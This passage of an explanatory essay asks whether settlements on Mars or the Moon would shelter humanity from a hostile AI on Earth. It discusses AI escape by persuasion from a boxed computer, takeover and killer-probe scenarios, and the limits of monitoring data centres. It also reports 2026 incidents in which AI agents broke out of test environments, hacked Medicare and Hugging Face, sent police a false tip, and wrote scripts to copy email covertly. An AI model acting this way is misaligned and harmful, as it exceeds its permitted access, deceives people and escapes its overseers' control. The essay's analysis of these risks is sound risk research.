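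The signal delay doesn't give the settlers more warning either, because the warning travels no faster than the attack. Suppose an AI sends a harmful program to Mars at noon, and engineers on Earth discover it and radio a warning at one o'clock. If Mars is 20 light-minutes away, the program arrives at 12:20 and the warning at 1:20, an hour too late, just as it would be on Earth. To gain time, the settlers would have to hold incoming data for a while before using it, and people on Earth can do that too.

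### Messages nobody can prove safe

An AI might not need to break into anything if it could persuade settlers to help it. It could imitate a settler's mother or the head of a space agency, or offer the design for a better air filter. Hippke and Learned (2018) examined this danger in messages from aliens in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, and most of their reasoning also applies to messages from Earth.

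Hippke and Learned begin with the safest messages, plain text and simple images. People can study these on paper, so any harm has to come from what the message means. But people need a computer to read a long technical message. Hippke and Learned point out that even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, is a full programming language, so a document written in it is also a program. If the sender has compressed the message, the reader has to run the sender's instructions to unpack it.

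Other researchers had suggested opening such messages on an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned imagine a very strict version, a computer in a box on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The message contains an AI that offers to answer questions, and people have to talk to it to gain anything from running it. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10 percent more computing power. That seems reasonable, but further trades follow and nobody knows where to stop. Or it might offer the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. If the secret got out, a public movement might demand the AI's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI has some chance of escaping in any period, so it will get out sooner or later.

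That last step assumes that people keep the AI running indefinitely and never make the box much safer. They could instead ask for one design, destroy the computer and spend ten years checking the design. The central claim, that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty, is better supported. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general method can answer, for every possible program, any interesting question about what the program will do. Engineers can still prove useful facts about particular programs, usually small ones that they wrote to make such proofs easier. Settlers could refuse to run any program without such a proof, but they would have to give up most of today's software.

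Hippke and Learned think the risk from an alien message is very small and strongly encourage people to read one. Settlers on Mars would have less reason to relax about messages from Earth after an AI had taken over there. Unlike aliens, the AI would know the settlers' software, languages and families. The settlers would also be used to receiving thousands of complex messages a day from Earth and might not know when the AI had started sending them. Accepting only plain text, printed on paper, would keep out programs but not good arguments or convincing lies.

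A signal delay of minutes would slow a hostile AI's attempts to persuade settlers from Earth, but people have persuaded each other by letter for thousands of years. If the settlers ran an AI sent with the message, it could talk to them without the delay.

### Updates and the machines already there

Harmful software could reach a space settlement in an update that the settlers had asked for. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk lost every copy of a database that its network needed to recognise users, except for one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the computer offline. Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy, which survived because the computer was disconnected, not because it was far from headquarters.

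A settlement could copy this on purpose by holding every update for a month, about two thousand times as long as the longest light delay. That would have stopped the 2017 attack, but not the hackers who hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, because they began in March 2020 and nobody noticed until December. Holding updates also delays security repairs. In May 2017 another destructive program, WannaCry, spread among computers whose owners had not installed a repair that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

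These were all attacks by people. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems.

The threat may be hardest to block if it comes from the settlers' own machines, because nothing has to cross space. If the air plant on Mars runs on the same AI model as power stations on Earth, and the model has a hidden flaw, both copies could fail under similar conditions without any contact between them. When Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew in 1996, its backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one. The same error shut down both within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight.

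Light delay probably makes this danger worse. Engineers cannot steer a rover on Mars as it moves, so NASA's Perseverance chooses most of its own route. For the same reason, a Martian town would need machines that could handle emergencies without advice from Earth. Settlers farther away would have to trust the AI they brought even more.

Settlers could lower the risk by running vital equipment on simple controllers with hand-operated valves, and by buying systems from several suppliers. That may be hard if one company builds the town. SpaceX has merged with Musk's AI company, which Scientific American mentions as a possible reason for SpaceX's turn towards the Moon. In *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, Adam Becker objects that people in Musk's Mars colony would depend on SpaceX for everything, even air. Becker is worried about corporate power, but the same dependence would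 let one bad piece of software spread through the whole town.

### Pursuit by spacecraft

An AI in control of Earth's factories could also send machines, which wouldn't need air, food or a way home. Rendall argued that an AI can travel between worlds as information only if someone at the other end receives it. One of his readers replied that a killer probe needs no receiver and would be far easier to send than a human colony.

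The wait between launch windows would give the settlers some protection, as it would against a pandemic, but a 20-minute light delay would make no difference to an attack that takes months or years to arrive.

Rendall expects distance to favour the defenders here too, if they can see a probe coming. But a small town would face an AI with a planet's industry that could build a hundred probes in the two years between launch windows. Another comment points out that settlements elsewhere in the solar system would be more fragile than Earth, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Going further out would give the settlers more time, but probably not enough to change the outcome.

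### Whether it would bother

Rendall's better argument is that a misaligned AI probably would not want to wipe out hermit settlements elsewhere in the solar system, which he says would need "a strange set of motives". The reader who raised killer probes partly agreed, and said most misaligned AIs would not care about hunting down tiny remnants of humanity. This reader thought the danger comes from the few that would, and called them "extinctionist".

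Cost would not deter an AI that had even a slight reason to attack. NASA's Perseverance mission to Mars cost about $2.7 billion, roughly one part in 40,000 of the world's annual economic output. An AI that controlled the world economy could afford to send something to Mars as a precaution.

A hostile AI might have a reason to attack settlers on another planet if it saw them as future rivals. People who can make their own computer chips may one day build a superintelligence with different goals, and it would be easiest to stop them while they were few. But a town struggling to replace its pumps would be no threat for decades, and the AI could keep watch instead. The threat would grow as the settlers became more self-sufficient.

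A hostile AI might also expand beyond Earth to get more resources. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much. Starting from that level of use, an AI that doubled its energy use every year would need all of that sunlight after about 13 years, and its waste heat would have made Earth unlivable well before then. To keep growing, it would have to collect energy elsewhere, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. It might take apart asteroids or Mercury before it wanted anything on Mars. An AI that was indifferent to the settlers could therefore leave them alone for years or even centuries, but only temporarily, and they would have no control over how long.

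The discussion under Rendall's post also raises an objection that is harder to answer. An AI that ignored a space colony because it didn't care about small, distant groups might also ignore the Sentinelese, an isolated people on a small island in the Indian Ocean, and humanity would then survive without any settlement. If the AI wanted every available resource, it would come for their island and eventually for a colony on Pluto. Musk told Isaacson that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would probably want to preserve humanity, because people are an interesting part of it, but such an AI would likewise have as much reason to spare people on Earth as people in a settlement.

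So a settlement makes a difference only if the AI kills everyone on Earth, including the islanders, and then stops. That could happen if it killed people as a side effect of what it was doing to Earth, released a pathogen that never left the planet, or destroyed itself along with its makers. The last kind of catastrophe best fits Garrett's theory about the silent sky. These cases are plausible, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely they are, and Ord's "almost completely" is also a judgement.

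### Settlements that cut themselves off

Rendall's strongest reply to Ord depends on the number of settlements. He expects people to settle new worlds for many reasons. Some will go to get away from Earth's civilisation on religious, moral or aesthetic grounds, and others may go to preserve humanity. Many such groups would refuse contact with other planets, partly because they had read warnings like Ord's. Rendall admits that their controls would not block all contact, since even totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. But if there were enough settlements, only a few would have to succeed in isolating themselves for humanity to have a long future.

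The arithmetic supports him if there are many settlements. Let *h* be the chance that a given settlement isolates itself in time and then survives alone, and suppose the settlements succeed or fail independently. With *n* of them:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

| Chance for each settlement | 1 settlement | 10 settlements | 100 settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 10% | about 63% |
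| 3% | 3% | about 26% | about 95% |
| 10% | 10% | about 65% | nearly 100% |

In the discussion, Rendall suggested ten settlements within the solar system as an example. Whether ten would be enough depends on *h*, the product of several probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of settlements would cut contact in time, that 20 percent of those could live without Earth, and that half of the self-sufficient ones would avoid building a dangerous AI of their own. Then *h* is 3 percent, and ten settlements have only about a one in four chance of leaving any survivors.

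The assumption of independence is optimistic, because an AI that decided to send probes to one hermit settlement would probably send them to all. If there is an even chance that it would do so and succeed, every figure in the table falls by half, and no number of settlements can raise the chance of survival above 50 percent.

Dependence on Earth is the most immediate problem. A settlement that imports its pumps has to stay in contact with Earth to order them and has to accept the shipments. Modern pumps contain chips and software, so a settlement that refused messages but accepted cargo would still be open to attack. It could isolate itself fully only once it was self-sufficient, which may take a century. Even then, it would have to cut contact before a harmful message or shipment arrived, and it would be difficult to decide when to do so.

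Rendall also imagines settlements that give up modern technology, or lose it in a catastrophe, and live on in Neolithic conditions. People can do something like this on Earth. In 1978 Soviet geologists found a family of religious dissenters who had lived alone in the Siberian forest for about 40 years and had never heard of the Second World War. When their metal kettles rusted through, they made containers from birch bark, which they could not put on a fire. The family nearly starved, and the mother died of hunger in 1961, but they always had air to breathe. One of Rendall's readers objected that people on another planet would almost certainly need technology at least as good as ours just to stay alive. On Mars, settlers with only Stone Age technology would die within hours. Rendall's idea could work only on a planet with breathable air, and nobody has found one.

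That need for technology makes it harder for settlers to avoid AI. A small town short of workers would have strong reasons to automate, and a town that could make good computers could eventually build dangerous systems. Isolation would keep out a hostile AI from Earth, but the town would then have to do its own safety research, without learning which designs had already failed elsewhere.

Rendall suggests that some settlements would use superintelligence to block communication with other worlds. Musk and Sam Altman reasoned similarly when they founded the AI company OpenAI in 2015. According to Isaacson, they thought many competing AI systems would be safer than a few because the systems would check one another. That might work if the systems were about equally powerful, but an isolated settlement's system would have far fewer computers than one that had taken over Earth. The settlers would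 also have to get its goals right without help, and if they could do that, people on Earth might have been able to do it too.

Isolation is therefore a reasonable answer to Ord in a distant future with hundreds of self-sufficient worlds, but it is a weak argument for a first settlement on Mars, which would be alone, short of supplies and full of imported machines.

### Robots and AI computing in space

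Robots may reach Mars before people do. Before SpaceX gave priority to the Moon, Musk predicted that an uncrewed Starship would carry an Optimus robot to Mars by late 2026, according to Global Village Space. No Starship has gone there yet. Sending robots first makes sense because they can set up power and air before anyone's life depends on them. But a hostile AI that could take control of those robots would not need to send a spacecraft, because the machines that built the settlement could also open an airlock or turn off a pump once people had moved in.

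Plans for AI in orbit are further along. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million of them as data centres, a project the company calls Starmind. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that opponents, including Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical Society, raised concerns such as collisions and debris. It adds that Google is exploring a similar idea. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that the satellites would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, have as much as 250 kilowatts of solar power each, and connect to Earth through SpaceX's Starlink network. A million of them at full power would generate 250 gigawatts, about half of average US electricity use.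 SpaceX may never build that many, and it will lose the licence if the first one isn't working by November 2033.

These satellites would not carry AI to another world, since the highest would be hundreds of times closer to Earth than the Moon is. They could still make a shared disaster more likely by helping an AI outlive its makers. A nuclear winter would darken solar panels on the ground but not in orbit, and no one could stop a runaway system there by walking into a building and cutting the power. This protection would be temporary for now, because satellites wear out and their replacements come from factories on Earth. SpaceX's proposed lunar factories for AI satellites would weaken that limit if they ever ran without supplies from Earth. An AI with its own power, computers and factories in space would also find it much easier to reach Mars.

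The same projects could help settlers, since data centres might fund the rockets that a settlement needs. Musk now says humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remains concerned about safety, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). Someone who values all conscious minds equally might welcome that outcome, but it would not reassure someone who wants a settlement so that people survive.

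SpaceX's choice of the Moon also removes most of the protection that Musk described in July. A radio signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and return. In 1970 and 1971, Soviet operators in Crimea drove a rover about ten kilometres across the Moon by radio, watching through its cameras. An AI on Earth could control machines in a lunar city the same way, without sending a copy of itself.

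## What could be seen from another world, and how early

Settlers can turn away an infected ship or stop accepting messages from Earth only if they learn in time that something is wrong. Their warning lead, the time between hearing of a danger and its arrival, depends on how fast the danger travels and how soon somebody notices it.

### How far ahead the news arrives

Suppose a danger sets out from one world towards another at speed *v*, across a distance *D*, and somebody sees it leave. The news travels at the speed of light, *c*, so it takes *D*/*c* to arrive, while the danger takes *D*/*v*. The difference is:

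warning lead = *D*/*v* − *D*/*c*

| Danger | News takes | Danger takes | Warning lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected ship from Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | about six months | nearly six months |
| Craft at 1% of the speed of light, from 20 light-minutes away | 20 minutes | 2,000 minutes | 33 hours |
| Craft at 99% of the speed of light, from 4.25 light-years away | 4.25 years | about 4.29 years | about 16 days |
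| Laser beam or vacuum decay | same as the danger | same as the news | none |

The signal delay hardly matters for a danger that moves as slowly as a present-day rocket. At half the speed of light, the warning time equals the one-way light time, and it shrinks towards zero as the danger's speed approaches that of light. A craft flying from the nearest star at 99 percent of the speed of light would take more than four years to get here, but nobody on Earth could know about it until 16 days before it arrived.

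These leads are upper limits. If nobody sees the departure, *D* is only the distance left when somebody first spots the danger. Astronomers who first noticed the slower craft one light-minute from Mars would have 99 minutes. A very fast launch might produce a flash that is easy to see, since a one-tonne craft at 99 percent of the speed of light carries roughly as much energy as humanity uses in a year. But somebody would have to be watching the right star when the flash arrived and recognise it as a launch.

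Observers can gain time by watching preparations, such as the building of a giant laser mirror.

Some dangers can harm a Mars settlement without travelling there from Earth. If a war on Earth ended all shipments to Mars, the settlers would hear within minutes and could adapt while their stores lasted. They might get no warning of a hidden flaw in their own AI, because the flaw would already be on Mars.

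### Solar storms, missiles and nuclear war

Solar eruptions are a regular test of the formula. Their light and radio waves reach Earth in about eight minutes, and the fastest particles can follow within tens of minutes. The cloud of magnetised gas that threatens power grids usually takes one to three days, though a fast one, moving at 2,000 kilometres a second, takes about 21 hours.

NASA plans to track the early radio bursts with SunRISE, six small satellites that will work as one radio telescope. According to dpa-AFX's *NASA's SunRISE Mission To Launch No Earlier Than Mid-2027* (2026), this could improve forecasts of the particles, which can damage satellites and affect astronauts. The damage from a gas cloud depends on the direction of its magnetic field, which forecasters still can't measure reliably until the cloud reaches spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. A fast cloud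 reaches Earth less than 13 minutes later.

Missiles also leave people on Earth little time. American warning satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch, which gives about half an hour's warning before a missile from another continent lands. Settlers on Mars would have months before a warhead on an ordinary rocket reached them.

Settlers could also see a nuclear war on Earth for themselves. A one-megaton bomb releases about a third of its energy, roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁵ joules, as light and heat in a few seconds. Earth reflects about 5 × 10¹⁶ joules of sunlight every second. For those few seconds, one bomb would add about one percent to the light of a fully lit Earth, and it would stand out much more against the night side.

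Settlers on Mars would see little detail on Earth. A telescope with a 2.4-metre mirror, the same width as Hubble's, could distinguish features about 15 kilometres across when the planets are closest and about 110 kilometres across when they are farthest apart. At closest approach, Earth's night side also faces Mars, and Earth appears close to the Sun in the Martian sky. When the planets are on opposite sides of the Sun, glare can hide Earth for days or weeks. Settlers would need satellites near Earth to get detailed pictures.

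### Diseases that nobody can see from orbit

Satellites are little help in detecting a new disease. In early 2020 scientists used them to measure a sharp fall in air pollution over China, but lockdowns caused the fall, and they began weeks after doctors had noticed the illness. Later that year, researchers at Boston University and Harvard counted cars outside hospitals in satellite pictures of Wuhan and suggested that the outbreak had started by the autumn of 2019. Critics objected that hospitals get busy for many reasons and that the pictures were hard to compare.

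Clinics and laboratories give the useful warnings, and radio can carry them to Mars in minutes. Suppose a ship had left for Mars in mid-December 2019 with an infected passenger. The settlers could have heard about the unexplained pneumonia on 31 December and received the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January, which would have left them about five months to prepare tests before the ship arrived. The same system would give little warning of a pathogen that spread for years without making anyone ill.

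### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers can do much better than the formula with asteroids because they can calculate an orbit years ahead. The case of asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how well this can work and where it can fail.

Asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, passed Earth on 25 December 2024 without anyone noticing. The European Space Agency's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon?* (2025) explains that it came from the direction of the Sun, a blind spot for telescopes on the ground. If it had been on course to hit Earth that day, nobody would have had any warning. A smaller asteroid came from the same blind spot in 2013 and exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, where broken glass injured about 1,500 people.

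Two days after the asteroid 2024 YR4 made its closest approach to Earth, a telescope in Chile photographed it as part of ATLAS, a NASA-funded search for asteroids that may hit Earth. Astronomers confirmed and announced the discovery within twelve hours (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Monitoring centres then found that the asteroid might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. If it had been on course to hit, people would have had nearly eight years to respond.

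The estimated chance of a collision rose for weeks, although the asteroid's course had not changed. A simplified example shows why. Suppose astronomers know that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and every point is equally likely. Earth is 12,756 kilometres wide and lies on the line, so the chance of a collision is about 1.3 percent. If better measurements halve the line and Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to about 2.6 percent. If they show that the line no longer touches Earth, the chance drops to zero.

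| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | formal international warning |
| 18 February | 2.8% | peak of ESA's estimate |
| 19 February | about 1.4% | new measurements from a large telescope in Chile |
| 21 February | 0.16% | more measurements |
| 25 February | 0.001% | end of the alert |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued the formal warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which described a risk corridor that included the eastern Pacific, northern South America and Africa. NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1 percent, slightly higher than ESA's. ESA (2025) kept a public log of the changes, which ends with the all-clear.

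Astronomers were also running out of time, because the asteroid was fading as it moved away. Bright moonlight stopped all observations for about a week in February, and by then only large telescopes could detect the asteroid. Micheli and colleagues report that a search of old images had found it as a faint streak in one from 25 December. A second image from that night was useless because the spinning asteroid had its dimmest side towards the camera. If the asteroid had faded a few weeks sooner, governments might have faced a risk of nearly 3 percent until it returned in 2028.

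The last observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2025 left a 4.3 percent chance that it would hit the Moon in 2032, which researchers thought might endanger astronauts there and satellites around Earth. *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) describes how two astronomers found a chance to observe it again before 2028, using the James Webb Space Telescope. In February 2026 the asteroid was as faint as an almond at the distance of the Moon. Their measurements reduced the uncertainty in its position from 0.7 to 0.05 arcseconds and showed that it will miss the Moon, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

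On 5 March, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 and said it would pass about 21,200 kilometres above the Moon's surface. The asteroid will not hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years, according to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026).

### Closing the gaps in the asteroid search

Astronomers have probably found fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, each of which could devastate a region. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile started a ten-year survey of the southern sky in June 2026, according to the US Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). Discover Magazine's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Recently Spotted Around 11,000 Asteroids* (2026) reports that astronomers had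 already used about six weeks of test observations to find more than 11,000 new asteroids, including 33 near-Earth objects. Lrytas' *Jau renka kosminį asteroidų derlių* (2026) says the survey should raise the known share of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres from about 40 to about 70 percent.

Rubin cannot remove the blind spot near the Sun. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to search closer to the Sun, is due to launch in September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. It will work for at least five years from a point about 1.5 million kilometres sunward of Earth. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) predicts that in that time the telescope will detect half of the asteroids about 125 metres wide on orbits that pass very close to the Sun, and 90 percent of those wider than 400 metres.

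ESA plans a similar telescope, NEOMIR, for the early 2030s, and thinks it would have found 2024 YR4 about a month sooner. Conversi (2023) gives NEOMIR an 87 percent chance of detecting a 35-metre asteroid coming from the Sun's direction, with an average warning of a month. Later calculations for 2024 YR4 and the Chelyabinsk object give shorter warnings of several days with NEOMIR and only hours with NEO Surveyor, though even a few hours would let people move away from windows.

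These telescopes mainly help defend against local destruction, since astronomers have already found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. Large comets are harder to anticipate because some arrive from the outer solar system for the first time in recorded history. In January 2013 an astronomer in Australia discovered one that passed about 140,000 kilometres from Mars in October 2014. NASA had 21 months' notice and arranged for its Mars orbiters to be behind the planet when the dust was thickest. The warning from Earth protected the orbiters, but people had no means of stopping the comet if it had been about to hit Mars.

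### How the end of a civilisation would look

Observers who miss the approach of a disaster may still see its effects. In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) asked how astronomers could recognise that a civilisation on a distant planet had destroyed itself. Using Earth as an example, they estimated how long each sign of the destruction would last.

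| Cause | What astronomers might see | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | a flash, glowing air, damaged ozone, then dust | up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | gases from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Self-copying machines that consume living things | dusty air and deserts of tiny machines | more than 1,000 years |
| Industrial pollution | artificial gases in the air | 10 to 100,000 years |
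| Collisions between satellites | a ring of debris around the planet | up to 100,000 years |

In a nuclear war, radioactive fallout would make the upper air glow green, and nitrogen oxides from the explosions would damage the ozone layer. Dust would then hide much of both effects. An asteroid impact could also fill the air with dust, so astronomers would need to see several of these signs in quick succession to be confident that a war had caused them.

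The flash of a nuclear war would not be visible from another star. Stevens and colleagues calculate that if most of Earth's nuclear weapons exploded, an observer would have to be within about eight times the distance between Earth and the Sun for the flash to look as bright as a relatively nearby gamma-ray burst. Mars is well within that range. But their comparison ignores the air, which would absorb most of the gamma rays from bombs exploded near the ground. American satellites built to detect nuclear tests near the ground had sensors for visible light instead. In 1979 one of them recorded a double flash near the southern tip of Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion, and experts still disagree about what it was.

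A disease that killed only people would leave a faint trace. Decaying bodies would release about 100,000 tonnes of a sulphur gas called methanethiol, but sunlight would quickly break it down. Astronomers would have about a year to detect the ethane and methane that remained. If the disease killed all animals, the gases would keep forming for about 30 years and be easier to detect.

Industrial gases can show roughly when a civilisation's factories stopped making them. Some chlorofluorocarbons, which people once used widely in refrigerators, break down within decades, while others last for thousands of years. If astronomers found only the long-lived kinds, that would suggest production had stopped long enough ago for the others to break down. But they might not be able to tell whether the inhabitants had died out, switched to cleaner chemicals or, as Stevens and colleagues add, been overtaken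 by superintelligence.

Settlers on Mars would soon notice if Earth stopped answering radio messages, so they would not need to wait for changes in its air. The atmospheric evidence would be more useful later, when they had to decide whether Earth was safe to visit. At interstellar distances, most of these signs would be evidence about the past rather than a warning.

### What satellites show about AI

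Large data centres are fairly easy to find from orbit. They turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI published a database of large American data centres, based partly on satellite pictures and building permits. Its analysts counted and measured the cooling fans to estimate how much power each site could use, and followed construction by comparing pictures taken at different times.

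Power gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do. A one-gigawatt data centre could run about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they could do about 2 × 10²⁷ calculations, roughly a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer chips would do more with the same power. Governments could use such estimates to check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of data centres, although a country might hide smaller sites or spread the work among many ordinary ones.

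The pictures cannot show what the computers are doing, because a site gives off similar heat whether they are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous system. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined six ways governments could check compliance with rules on developing and using AI. These rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. All six require access to the equipment or to people who know what is happening inside.

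Even full access might not reveal what an AI system would do if it had more power. People also have difficulty judging each other's intentions. In late 2021 satellite pictures showed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine, but several European governments doubted until the last days that Russia would invade. An army has to move before it attacks, whereas the AI models that escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment in 2026 caused no change that a satellite could have detected.

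A telescope on Mars would be even less useful for this. With a Hubble-sized mirror, it could distinguish patches of Earth by their heat only if they were at least about 280 kilometres wide. A one-gigawatt data centre would supply less than a ten-thousandth of the heat from a patch that size. Settlers would therefore depend on satellites around Earth and on whoever controlled their data.

### Learning from another world's failure

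Garrett hopes that settlers at other outposts would immediately learn from an AI disaster. For that to happen, the failure has to be visible, the settlers have to understand it, and they have to hear about it from a source that the AI has not compromised.

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, people struggled to find out what had happened and why. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced it only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away had detected the radiation. In August Soviet officials blamed the reactor's operators. In 1992 international advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design, partly because inserting its control rods could briefly increase the power. Engineers had noticed this effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it.

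Settlers on Mars could find it harder to learn from a disaster caused by a misaligned AI. An AI that behaved well until it controlled Earth's communications might leave no outward sign, unlike the Chernobyl accident, which sent radioactive dust into Sweden regardless of what officials said. The AI could then keep sending Mars the usual news and software. Even if the settlers learned that people on Earth had died, they might not know whether the AI had killed them deliberately, made a mistake or been used as a weapon.

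Suppose, for illustration, that the settlers have a 60 percent chance of seeing the failure, the same chance of understanding it if they see it, and the same chance of having a trustworthy source. They would then learn the right lesson only about one time in five.

Settlers would be harder to deceive if they watched Earth through a telescope than if they relied on radio, provided they could trust the telescope's software. If every city went dark, they would know that something terrible had happened, even if they were still receiving reassuring messages. Lights that stayed on would be much weaker evidence of safety, because an AI might keep the power stations running for its own use. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, British submarine commanders who fear that their country has been destroyed check whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. That is a sensible test for nuclear war,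 but an AI could easily keep a radio station on the air.

### Whether the observers need to live there

None of this observation requires settlers. Astronomers on Earth operated Webb from about 1.5 million kilometres away when they ruled out the lunar impact. Scientists have used cameras on the Perseverance rover to see sunspots on the far side of the Sun more than a week before they came into view from Earth. According to Conversi, a mission like NEOMIR would cost about 400 million euros, which is far less than a self-sufficient town would cost. Buying more instruments is therefore a better way to get earlier warnings for people on Earth.

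If everyone on Earth died, settlers on Mars could use observations of the disaster to decide whether to keep a ship in orbit, disconnect a computer or stay away from Earth. An uncrewed telescope on Mars might record the disaster perfectly, but no one on Earth would be left to receive its signals.

Settlers on Mars would also need instruments to protect themselves. On 24 December 2021 a rock probably between 5 and 12 metres wide hit Mars and left a crater about 150 metres across. Nobody had seen it coming, and scientists learned of it from the ground tremors and from pictures taken afterwards. Astronomers on Earth search mainly for asteroids that threaten Earth, so a Martian town would need its own search and the ability to repair its telescopes without Earth's help.

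## Communication delay and acting on a warning

Even if settlers have good telescopes and honest contacts on Earth, someone has to detect the danger and send a message, and the recipients have to authenticate it, decide what to do and act. A radio signal takes only 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. The other steps depend on people and institutions, and several incidents at AI companies in 2026 suggest how long those steps can take.

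### A warning that took three months

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, while looking for figures on medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The table counts from 19 June, the date in Australia when the breach occurred.

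| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| Send | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September | about 29 days |
| Authenticate | Staff noticed the email after almost 36 hours and confirmed the weakness on 15 September | about 5 days |
| Decide | The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email | about 4 days |
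| Act | Repairs began by 14 September | overlapped with the checking |

If the agency had been on Mars at its greatest distance from Earth, the radio delay would have added 22 minutes to a process that took about 92 days, or roughly one part in 6,000.

The delay had ordinary causes. OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of old test and training runs. The Australian government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it waited to send its email because it was "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It then wrote to a public mailbox for security tips. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked this mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says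 OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). A weekend added to the delay. OpenAI has since conceded that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, so nobody treated the matter as an emergency. People would presumably move faster if lives were at stake. OpenAI did move faster in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but it still took a week to learn that they had done it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that it already had. OpenAI then realised that both companies were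 investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI had received earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission a month before that. Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main family of models involved, then found one more version to shut down on 29 July.

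Other companies and researchers have also been slow to disclose incidents. Manifold Security examined 59 public incidents in which AI agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Manifold could not count undisclosed incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

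More cases came out in the autumn. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that 83 days earlier one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). On 28 September, the research group Transluce told the Canadian government about two apparently failed attempts to hack its national archives in May and June. OpenAI took only a few weeks to disclose, on 18 November, that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but had never run them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

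These delays are a problem for a settlement that relies on warnings from Earth. If an agent had sent a harmful program to Mars on the first day of a typical incident, the program would have arrived more than two months before the warning. Even a settlement that held every software update for a month would have installed the program before the warning arrived.

### Conversations across the solar system

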